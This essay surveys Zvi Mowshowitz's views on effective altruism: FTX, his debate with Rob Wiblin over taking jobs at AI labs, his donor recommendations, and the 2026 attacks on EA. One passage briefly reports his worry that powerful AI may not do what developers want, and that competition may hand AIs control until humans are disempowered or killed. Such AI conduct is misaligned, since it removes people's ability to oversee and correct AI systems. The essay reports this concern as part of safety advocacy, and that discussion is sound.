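One episode in the review complicates the case against EA's ideas, because people with much the same philosophy were on both sides of it. In 2018 Alameda's entire management team, which included committed EAs, turned on Bankman-Fried and left. He had agreed to run a new trading program only while he and someone else watched it. According to his co-founder Tara Mac Aulay, he switched it on as soon as she went home and then fell asleep. Mowshowitz credited EAs with noticing when someone is untrustworthy and caring about it.

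Mowshowitz did not hear the managers' complaints until FTX was collapsing, and he asked why EA's leaders had not passed them on to Yudkowsky. The failure to share them counts against EA's institutions more than against its philosophy.

### What EA's defenders said

MacAskill said publicly that anyone at FTX who had deceived people and committed fraud had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". EA's leaders had long warned against breaking ordinary moral rules for a greater good. The most upvoted post in the EA Forum's history condemned fraud in the service of EA, and its top comment pointed out that the Centre for Effective Altruism already explicitly condemned it.

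Mowshowitz replied that condemning fraud is a low bar that most fraudulent organisations clear. He added that what a teacher writes in books does not matter if people come away with the opposite message. In the review he called EA's prohibitions "unprincipled hacks" added to a system that tells people to maximise, and predicted that clever students would keep noticing this. He preferred virtue ethics, which starts from what makes a good person, and wanted people to ground themselves in love of the world and the people in it.

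The reader who had noticed the tension in his argument described EA differently. In this reader's version, people should follow common-sense morality first, then use their remaining time and energy to help others as effectively as they can. This makes the rule against fraud the starting point rather than a hack. Mowshowitz did not answer this on the Forum either. It is a good reply to him, though it describes how EA could work and not necessarily what Bankman-Fried learned from it.

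A reader of *Sadly, FTX* objected to Mowshowitz's claim that something was deeply wrong with utilitarianism in practice. The reader blamed people who applied the theory badly when the tradition offered better ways, rather than the theory itself. In his review, Mowshowitz argued briefly against treating everyone's interests alike, writing that society would fall apart if people did not care more about themselves and those close to them. But this is an argument from consequences, and a utilitarian can accept it as a reason for people to favour their families. Mowshowitz still did not make the case against the theory itself in the review, having put it off in 2022.

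Other critics doubted that philosophy had much to do with it. In the LessWrong comments on Mowshowitz's *Book Review*, one reader saw little evidence that EA had changed the course of Bankman-Fried's life, and advised against trusting a liar's account of his own motives. Mowshowitz had given a reason to believe the motives were real. In 2018, Alameda gave $1.5 million to EA causes while it was borrowing at 50% interest and in danger of going broke, which he thought was far too costly to be for show. The donation is fair evidence that Bankman-Fried was sincere, but it cannot show that he would have been honest without EA.

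Hoffman (2022) thought Mowshowitz was condemning FTX while declining to investigate the financial system it was part of. In his view, FTX had defrauded its users in a way that was normal for cryptocurrency, and had grown as ordinary financial firms do, by making promises with borrowed money. Mowshowitz agreed that crypto was full of crime, and wrote in the review that this was "not so unusual a case of fraud". If the fraud was ordinary, EA's main contribution may have been to supply Bankman-Fried with trusting staff and a good reputation.

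Scott Alexander defended EA's overall record in *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023), written while the movement was also under attack over the OpenAI board dispute. He estimated that EA had saved about 200,000 lives, mostly from malaria. He combined one charity's count of deaths prevented with an estimate that another could prevent a death for $5,000 to reach this figure. He also estimated that EA charities were saving about 50,000 lives a year, more than the United States would save by ending gun deaths, AIDS and melanoma and preventing an attack on the scale of 9/11. He called FTX "genuinely bad" but doubted that EA's failures cancelled out saving even one life. He argued that any movement that does a lot will sometimes have an agent who goes rogue.

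A commenter on the EA Forum, where Pablo (2023) had shared the essay, agreed that EA had done some really good things but did not think Alexander had shown it was good on balance. The commenter pointed out that most of the movement's leaders probably care most about global catastrophes, AI above all, and the malaria figures are not evidence about those.

Mowshowitz did not weigh the fraud against the lives saved in either of his FTX pieces, but he was not arguing that EA had done no good. When Lewis mocked EAs for moving on from poor children in Africa to future children in another galaxy, Mowshowitz defended them, writing that they at least try, while most philanthropy accomplishes little, and that AI and pandemics threaten people alive today. Alexander's figures are a strong argument against wanting EA to disappear, but they do not rebut Mowshowitz's prediction that its teaching will produce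 another disaster.

Mowshowitz thought EA had done "not anything like enough" to learn from FTX. A LessWrong commenter replied that EA had examined itself far more than most political movements would, and suggested forecasting whether another prominent EA would commit fraud. The same commenter knew people who had become lastingly more committed to honesty. Another commenter had seen the opposite, with Open Philanthropy worrying more about its image. This commenter also understood that MacAskill had written up his reflections, but that a charity board had asked him not to publish them because of the legal and publicity risks. Both commenters were giving insiders' impressions, evidently based on different acquaintances.

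### Whether the contest missed a warning

The contest entry about EA's dependence on Bankman-Fried's money, *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest* (2022), appeared on 31 August, about ten weeks before FTX's collapse. Its pseudonymous author pointed out that 80,000 Hours, EA's careers organisation, held up Bankman-Fried as an example without ever listing his donations as a possible conflict of interest. The author warned that a legal or ethical scandal around him would damage EA, so its members had a reason to play down criticism of him or keep quiet. The author wanted EA to publish such conflicts and build safeguards against them, and admitted to feeling some pressure not to antagonise the judges.

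The judges' decision not to give the entry a prize only partly supports Mowshowitz's 2022 complaint. The author accepted EA's stated mission, criticised particular people and organisations, and proposed remedies, which is the kind of criticism Mowshowitz expected the contest to favour. Its failure to win fits better with Alexander's view that specific criticism is what makes people uncomfortable, especially when it concerns the man funding the prizes. The judges may also simply have preferred other entries. The judge who singled it out did not agree with all its claims, and a prize is unlikely to have stopped the fraud.

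Mowshowitz's own entry did not mention FTX's problems. He said he therefore did not deserve his $1,000 and would donate or return it. He thought outsiders had enough information to see that Alameda might fail, and he called the collapse a "white swan", an ordinary risk rather than a freak event. He did not think anyone could have been confident that Bankman-Fried would take customers' deposits, but he had himself put the chance far too low. In *The Tragedy of SBF*, Aaronson complained of the "selective amnesia" that let respectable people claim they had always known, whereas Mowshowitz recorded what he had missed.

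In December 2021, Mowshowitz argued against seeking money and power for good ends. This came closer to a warning about FTX than his contest entry did, but he had not applied the argument to Bankman-Fried, the person it fit best.

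## Supporting AI safety while standing apart from EA, 2023 to 2026

A month after Mowshowitz reviewed *Going Infinite*, a fight at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, put EA back in the news. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. Two of the directors who voted to dismiss him had ties to EA, and both left the board. Many commentators concluded that EA and the fear of AI were much the same.

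Mowshowitz shares effective altruists' fear of AI but does not share most of their ethics. He explained much of his thinking in *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, an April 2024 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, EA's careers organisation. His case for concern rests on predictions. Developers may fail to make a powerful AI do what they want. Even if they succeed, people will compete with one another, and those who hand more decisions and resources to their AIs will tend to get ahead. He therefore thought that solving alignment, in the usual sense of getting AIs to follow instructions, would not be enough to keep humans in control, or probably even alive.

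These predictions may be wrong, but their accuracy doesn't depend on utilitarianism. The argument needs only one moral premise, that it would be terrible if everyone died, which someone who cares only about their own children can accept. Mowshowitz had accepted a version of this premise in his list of EA's assumptions.

He also resisted some of the ways EAs reason about AI risk. Wiblin asked what fraction of the effort should go to misaligned AI, to people misusing AI, and to wider problems such as AI-assisted coups. Mowshowitz thought it was wrong to think in percentages because society should put vastly more into all three. At most, he would ask where one more dollar helps most, and he chose the long-term problems.

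Mowshowitz and 80,000 Hours agreed that AI was dangerous, but they disagreed strongly about what was acceptable for a worried person to do about it.

### Whether to work at a leading AI lab

Wiblin asked whether people who worry about AI should work at the companies building it. Mowshowitz said the 80,000 Hours guidelines were "very wrong". He thought a safety job at a lab was acceptable if the applicant had checked that the work was real and would not end up making AI more capable. But he objected to people taking jobs at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to build the next frontier model while telling themselves that they were gaining influence or career capital (skills, contacts and reputation that may let a person do more good later). He called this "indefensible and insane" for someone who shared his view of the risk.

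Wiblin answered that the organisation's position was "it's complicated". Its advisers usually agreed about careers but disagreed widely on this question, and some people with good judgment thought it was insane not to take almost any job at a leading lab. Wiblin had no strong view. Mowshowitz replied that he was a moderate. He knew reasonable people who would have nothing to do with the labs, but he thought a person could consider Anthropic if they investigated it themselves and were ready to leave if asked to do something bad.

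Wiblin then made the best case for taking a capabilities job. He argued that a person would probably learn about cutting-edge AI faster at OpenAI than anywhere else. Because far more people work on capabilities than on safety, that person would also add proportionally less to capabilities than they would later add to safety.

Mowshowitz thought this counted the wrong people. OpenAI then had fewer than 1,000 employees, and only some of them worked on the next model. He also believed the labs hired everyone they could find above a certain standard, so a good recruit did not displace another qualified candidate. The labs have grown a great deal since, so each employee is now a smaller share of the workforce.

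Wiblin simplified the question by asking whether it would be a good trade if OpenAI's capabilities team and its alignment team each gained one equally able person. He suspected it would. Mowshowitz guessed it wouldn't, though he said the answer wasn't obvious. He reasoned that the alignment team was part of a larger field whose members cooperate, while the capabilities team was more or less alone at the front of the race.

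Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose the lab has 300 people on capabilities and 30 on alignment:

one more capabilities worker: 1/300 ≈ 0.3%

one more alignment worker, counting the lab alone: 1/30 ≈ 3.3%

one more alignment worker, counting a field of 600: 1/600 ≈ 0.17%

The trade looks good if the right group to count is the lab's alignment team, but bad if it is the whole field. Neither man had figures to show which group to count, and a 1% gain in safety may not be worth the same as a 1% gain in capabilities.

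### His case against doing harm first and good later

Mowshowitz thought that even if the trade were good, it was a poor guide for one person planning to work on capabilities first and safety later. After several years, the person might no longer want to switch, or the lab might not let them expand the safety team. One more safety researcher would also be worth less by then because the field would have grown.

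He also objected on moral grounds, saying that people should not do active harm in the hope of helping later, and compared the plan to joining the tobacco company Philip Morris to be in a position to do good. When Wiblin asked if this was a strict prohibition, Mowshowitz said that would be too harsh. But he supposed that perhaps 2,000 people in the world were doing the most destructive work available, and thought that asking people to get their career capital somewhere else was a very small request.

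To show which trades he would accept, he compared two people who fly on private jets. One buys carbon offsets for each flight. The other flies now because it helps in business, and plans to work on climate advocacy after making a trillion dollars. He accepted the first approach and rejected the second. He had said something similar in 2021 about seeking money and power for good ends, and about Bankman-Fried after FTX collapsed.

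Wiblin tested the principle with a harder example, in which some animal advocates took ordinary jobs in factory farming, learned how the industry worked, and later used the knowledge at an advocacy group. He did not know if this was wise but couldn't dismiss it. Mowshowitz doesn't share these advocates' view of farming, but said that even a few seconds of imagining that he did made him sick to his stomach. He could understand going undercover to photograph what happened on a farm, but not making the farm more efficient. He allowed that the plan might sometimes work.

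The example helps Wiblin's argument because it separates the moral objection from the practical ones. If the advocate really does leave and help the animals, the objection that remains is mostly Mowshowitz's revulsion. Many people share this kind of revulsion, and Wiblin said that was probably for the best, since without it people could excuse all kinds of terrible things. But a utilitarian would ask why it should outweigh the animals saved. Mowshowitz has less need to answer this in the AI case, because he doubts that the plan would work.

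### Career capital and changing a lab from inside

Mowshowitz was sceptical of career capital in general. He thought people with real skills could build things and get into the right places without a famous employer, particularly in AI. His own career had followed this pattern, and he did not want his children to collect degrees and then join a corporation for the reputation it would give them. He called that path "mind killing" and cited his series on large organisations. He argued that people who spend years acquiring a reputation come to value what their organisation values. He allowed that a young company like OpenAI might be less bad in some of these ways.

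Mowshowitz's own career is weak evidence here, since few people become well-known bloggers. Wiblin had asked how much people learn inside the labs compared with outside them, and Mowshowitz did not compare the two directly. He said only that almost any other company building with AI would teach a person a lot while doing orders of magnitude less damage.

Wiblin also raised an argument about changing a lab's culture, though he admitted to some scepticism of it. The argument was that OpenAI's staff had shown their power in the fight over Altman, and that if everyone worried about AI refused to work there, only people without those worries would be left.

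Mowshowitz thought no animal advocate would accept the equivalent plan of joining a factory farm to argue for slightly bigger cages. He added that colleagues would not believe someone who called the work a threat to humanity and then did it every day. Stock options and enthusiastic friends at work would also give that person plenty of reasons to change their own mind. Wiblin replied that views about AI are less settled than views about meat, so one employee might persuade more people. Mowshowitz granted that this made the plan "marginally less crazy". By the end they largely agreed that the employee usually keeps waiting for a better moment to speak and never does.

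They also discussed the overhang argument, that slowing down research now will only make progress faster later, because computing power keeps growing in the meantime. Mowshowitz gave this some weight but argued that better models increase demand for chips, so advancing the models also speeds up the hardware. He added that people who believed only hardware mattered would be trying to slow it down, not working at OpenAI. Wiblin pointed out that one person can do very little about the chip industry.

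A more difficult problem is that safety work and capabilities work overlap. When the interview came up on the EA Forum, one reader advised people to check what a project does, since a team with "safety" in its name may still advance capabilities. Another replied that nearly all useful safety work does so to some extent, since an honest model, for example, is also a better product. The second reader thought people should ask how much a project advances capabilities relative to safety, and said that withholding the results from the labs would defeat the purpose, because the labs have to use them.

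This reply doesn't refute Mowshowitz's rule, but it makes the rule harder to apply. He had already noticed the difficulty when discussing Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's team for aligning AI much smarter than humans. Leike wanted to build AIs that could do alignment research and then direct as much of their effort as possible to it. Mowshowitz said this would help only if OpenAI chose well once it had such AIs, because they could also work on making AI more capable.

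80,000 Hours still recommends Anthropic to talented engineers. Critics within EA have objected that the company now sells its models commercially and to the military. In 2025, Mowshowitz still supported having safety staff at labs and thought the value of hiring one more was very high. But he worried that training programmes could supply the labs with capabilities researchers, and he told donors to avoid any that did.

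### Where he tells donors to give

He gave this warning in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, a guide for donors that combined his findings from two further rounds as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (Mowshowitz, 2025). In 2021 he had struggled to find good applicants, but by 2024 there were more than he could fund, and in 2025 there were more still. He mainly looked for groups that would help stop AI from killing everyone, especially those that could influence the policies of labs and governments. He also still wanted to fund mathematical research outside the mainstream.

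He had high confidence in each of the following groups, meaning he knew enough to be sure it was at least a good choice.

| Group | What it does | His comment |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Runs LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and an event venue | His first choice in any category |
| METR | Tests leading AI models for dangerous abilities | The "gold standard"; ideally the labs would pay for it |
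| Center for AI Safety | Research and political advocacy | Policy would be much worse without it |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Technology policy from the political right | Often disagrees with its writers, but they can talk to Republicans |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Campaigns for an international halt to AI progress | Deserves support even where he disagrees, but only from donors who share its aims |
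| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Policy research for governments | Should ideally have money from outside Open Philanthropy |
| Topos Institute | Mathematics for AI alignment | Probably amounts to nothing, but could matter a great deal |

Several of these groups have little to do with EA, and the list shows that he will support people he disagrees with if he thinks they reduce the danger. He did not boycott EA either, and listed a residence for people working on EA projects as well as Manifund, which lets chosen individuals give out its money. He was one of those individuals.

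His advice to donors was rather unlike EA's. He told them not to let anyone, including him, dictate what was important or convince them that they were awful people if they didn't follow a formula. He thought they should give where they had personal knowledge, because projects that were obviously good and easy to evaluate probably already had money. A donor's money would go further at a project that still needed funds because nobody else knew about it.

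EA donors often ask what one more dollar would achieve. Mowshowitz warned against asking only this, because donors who fund only what would otherwise close reward charities for putting their most important work at risk. He wanted donors to reward good past work as well, and to give some people money with no conditions. Anonymous donors fund his own writing this way, and he said they never try to influence it.

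Mowshowitz worried about donors leaving too many decisions to large institutions, "including those of Effective Altruism but also others". He stated his own position most clearly when discussing the Long-Term Future Fund. He did not know whether its process was fair, or whether it favoured insiders and people who fitted in with EA. He advised people to consider it only if they wanted to strengthen EA's existing institutions and practices as well as fund work on AI risk. "That's not my preference," he wrote, "but it could be yours."

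Lightcone shows the risk of relying on one large funder. In November 2024, a commenter on the EA Forum discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* reported that Lightcone had lost access to money from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. The commenter attributed the news to Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, and understood that the funders disliked the rationalist brand.

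But Mowshowitz's remedy has a problem that he complained about himself in 2021, when he said that knowing the right people helped applicants get grants. Donors who give to people they know will tend to give to their own circle. His first choice, Lightcone, is an example. He has long-standing relationships with everyone involved in it, publishes on its site, and sits on the board of the organisation that used to oversee it. He disclosed all this, so readers can discount his praise, but disclosure doesn't help an equally good group that he has never met.

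### The attacks of September 2026

By 2026 EA was a target for people who thought the danger from AI was exaggerated. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that leading figures in the Trump administration attacked the movement in mid-September. The Department of War posted that it was focused on "Americanism, not effective altruism". Gold (2026) described in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* an effort to promote AI that cast effective altruists as the enemy. President Trump also complained of their "doomerism". Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that critics called the attacks a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI.

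The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped to launch EA, defended its record in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026). He cited the $1.4 billion that GiveWell had directed to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. This is a good reason to think well of EA, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

Olvera (2026), a former diplomat who had gone to an EA conference in 2017, wrote in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that many members, including some who worked in AI safety, did not believe AI would kill everyone. If so, people can belong to EA without sharing the fear that Mowshowitz holds from outside it. An attack on the movement's philosophy therefore does not weaken the case for AI safety. It can still do political damage, since voters and officials may judge the case by the people they associate with it.

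### Anthropic and the overlap in people and money

Critics who say EA and AI safety cannot be separated in practice usually point to Anthropic. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, called it "basically an EA organization". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the 43rd person to sign an EA pledge to give away income, and once wrote a guest post for GiveWell. His sister Daniela, the company's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Bankman-Fried also invested in the company. But Daniela Amodei has said she does not identify with the term "effective altruism", and the Anthropic philosopher Amanda Askell has said EA is not a theme of the organisation.

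In May 2026, Mowshowitz's *What is Anthropic?* collected a Twitter argument about how Anthropic relates to its AI, Claude. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon had written that Anthropic "loves and worships" Claude and that Claude partly runs the company. Anthropic's staff disagreed. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thought the description fairly accurate and found the relationship "pretty scary", and Habryka agreed. Mowshowitz thought roon was exaggerating for effect but called the perspective useful.

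He was harder on OpenAI, whose staff were presenting their own AI as a mere tool. A true tool AI would do only the limited task requested and have no goals of its own. Mowshowitz liked the idea in principle, but he had argued for years that people would immediately turn such a tool into an agent that acts for itself, because agents are more useful. He thought this had already happened with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. He did not discuss EA in the post, and he judged both companies by what they were building and what they said about it.

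This approach works for judging a company's AI, but it doesn't address who is free to criticise the company. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that the movement was now too entangled with the AI industry and too willing to let AI take charge of the future. Mowshowitz had raised a similar concern when he told Wiblin that stock options and enthusiastic colleagues change people's minds. Yet Williams wanted "humanists" to lead instead, which assumes that people outside EA can take up the cause. The overlap Williams describes reflects who currently does and funds the work, and it could change.

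Money may make it harder to change. In September 2026, when it looked as if Anthropic might soon go public, Torres predicted that the sale would bring EA "billions and billions of dollars". In November, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argued that the movement's money increasingly went to effective altruists. It also reported that Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda Research, despite considerable uproar. Jacobin calls Manifund an EA fundraising body, so by that description Mowshowitz had agreed to distribute money through an EA body.

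In the 2025 guide, Mowshowitz too expected employees of Anthropic and OpenAI to have far more to give away once they could sell their shares, and he thought this strengthened the case for training new people and starting new groups. He urged these employees to discuss their giving with individuals they trusted, especially people they knew well, and not to let EA's institutions decide where the money went. Employees who follow this advice could fund a good deal of AI safety work without going through EA, though many of the people they know and trust are likely to be effective altruists.
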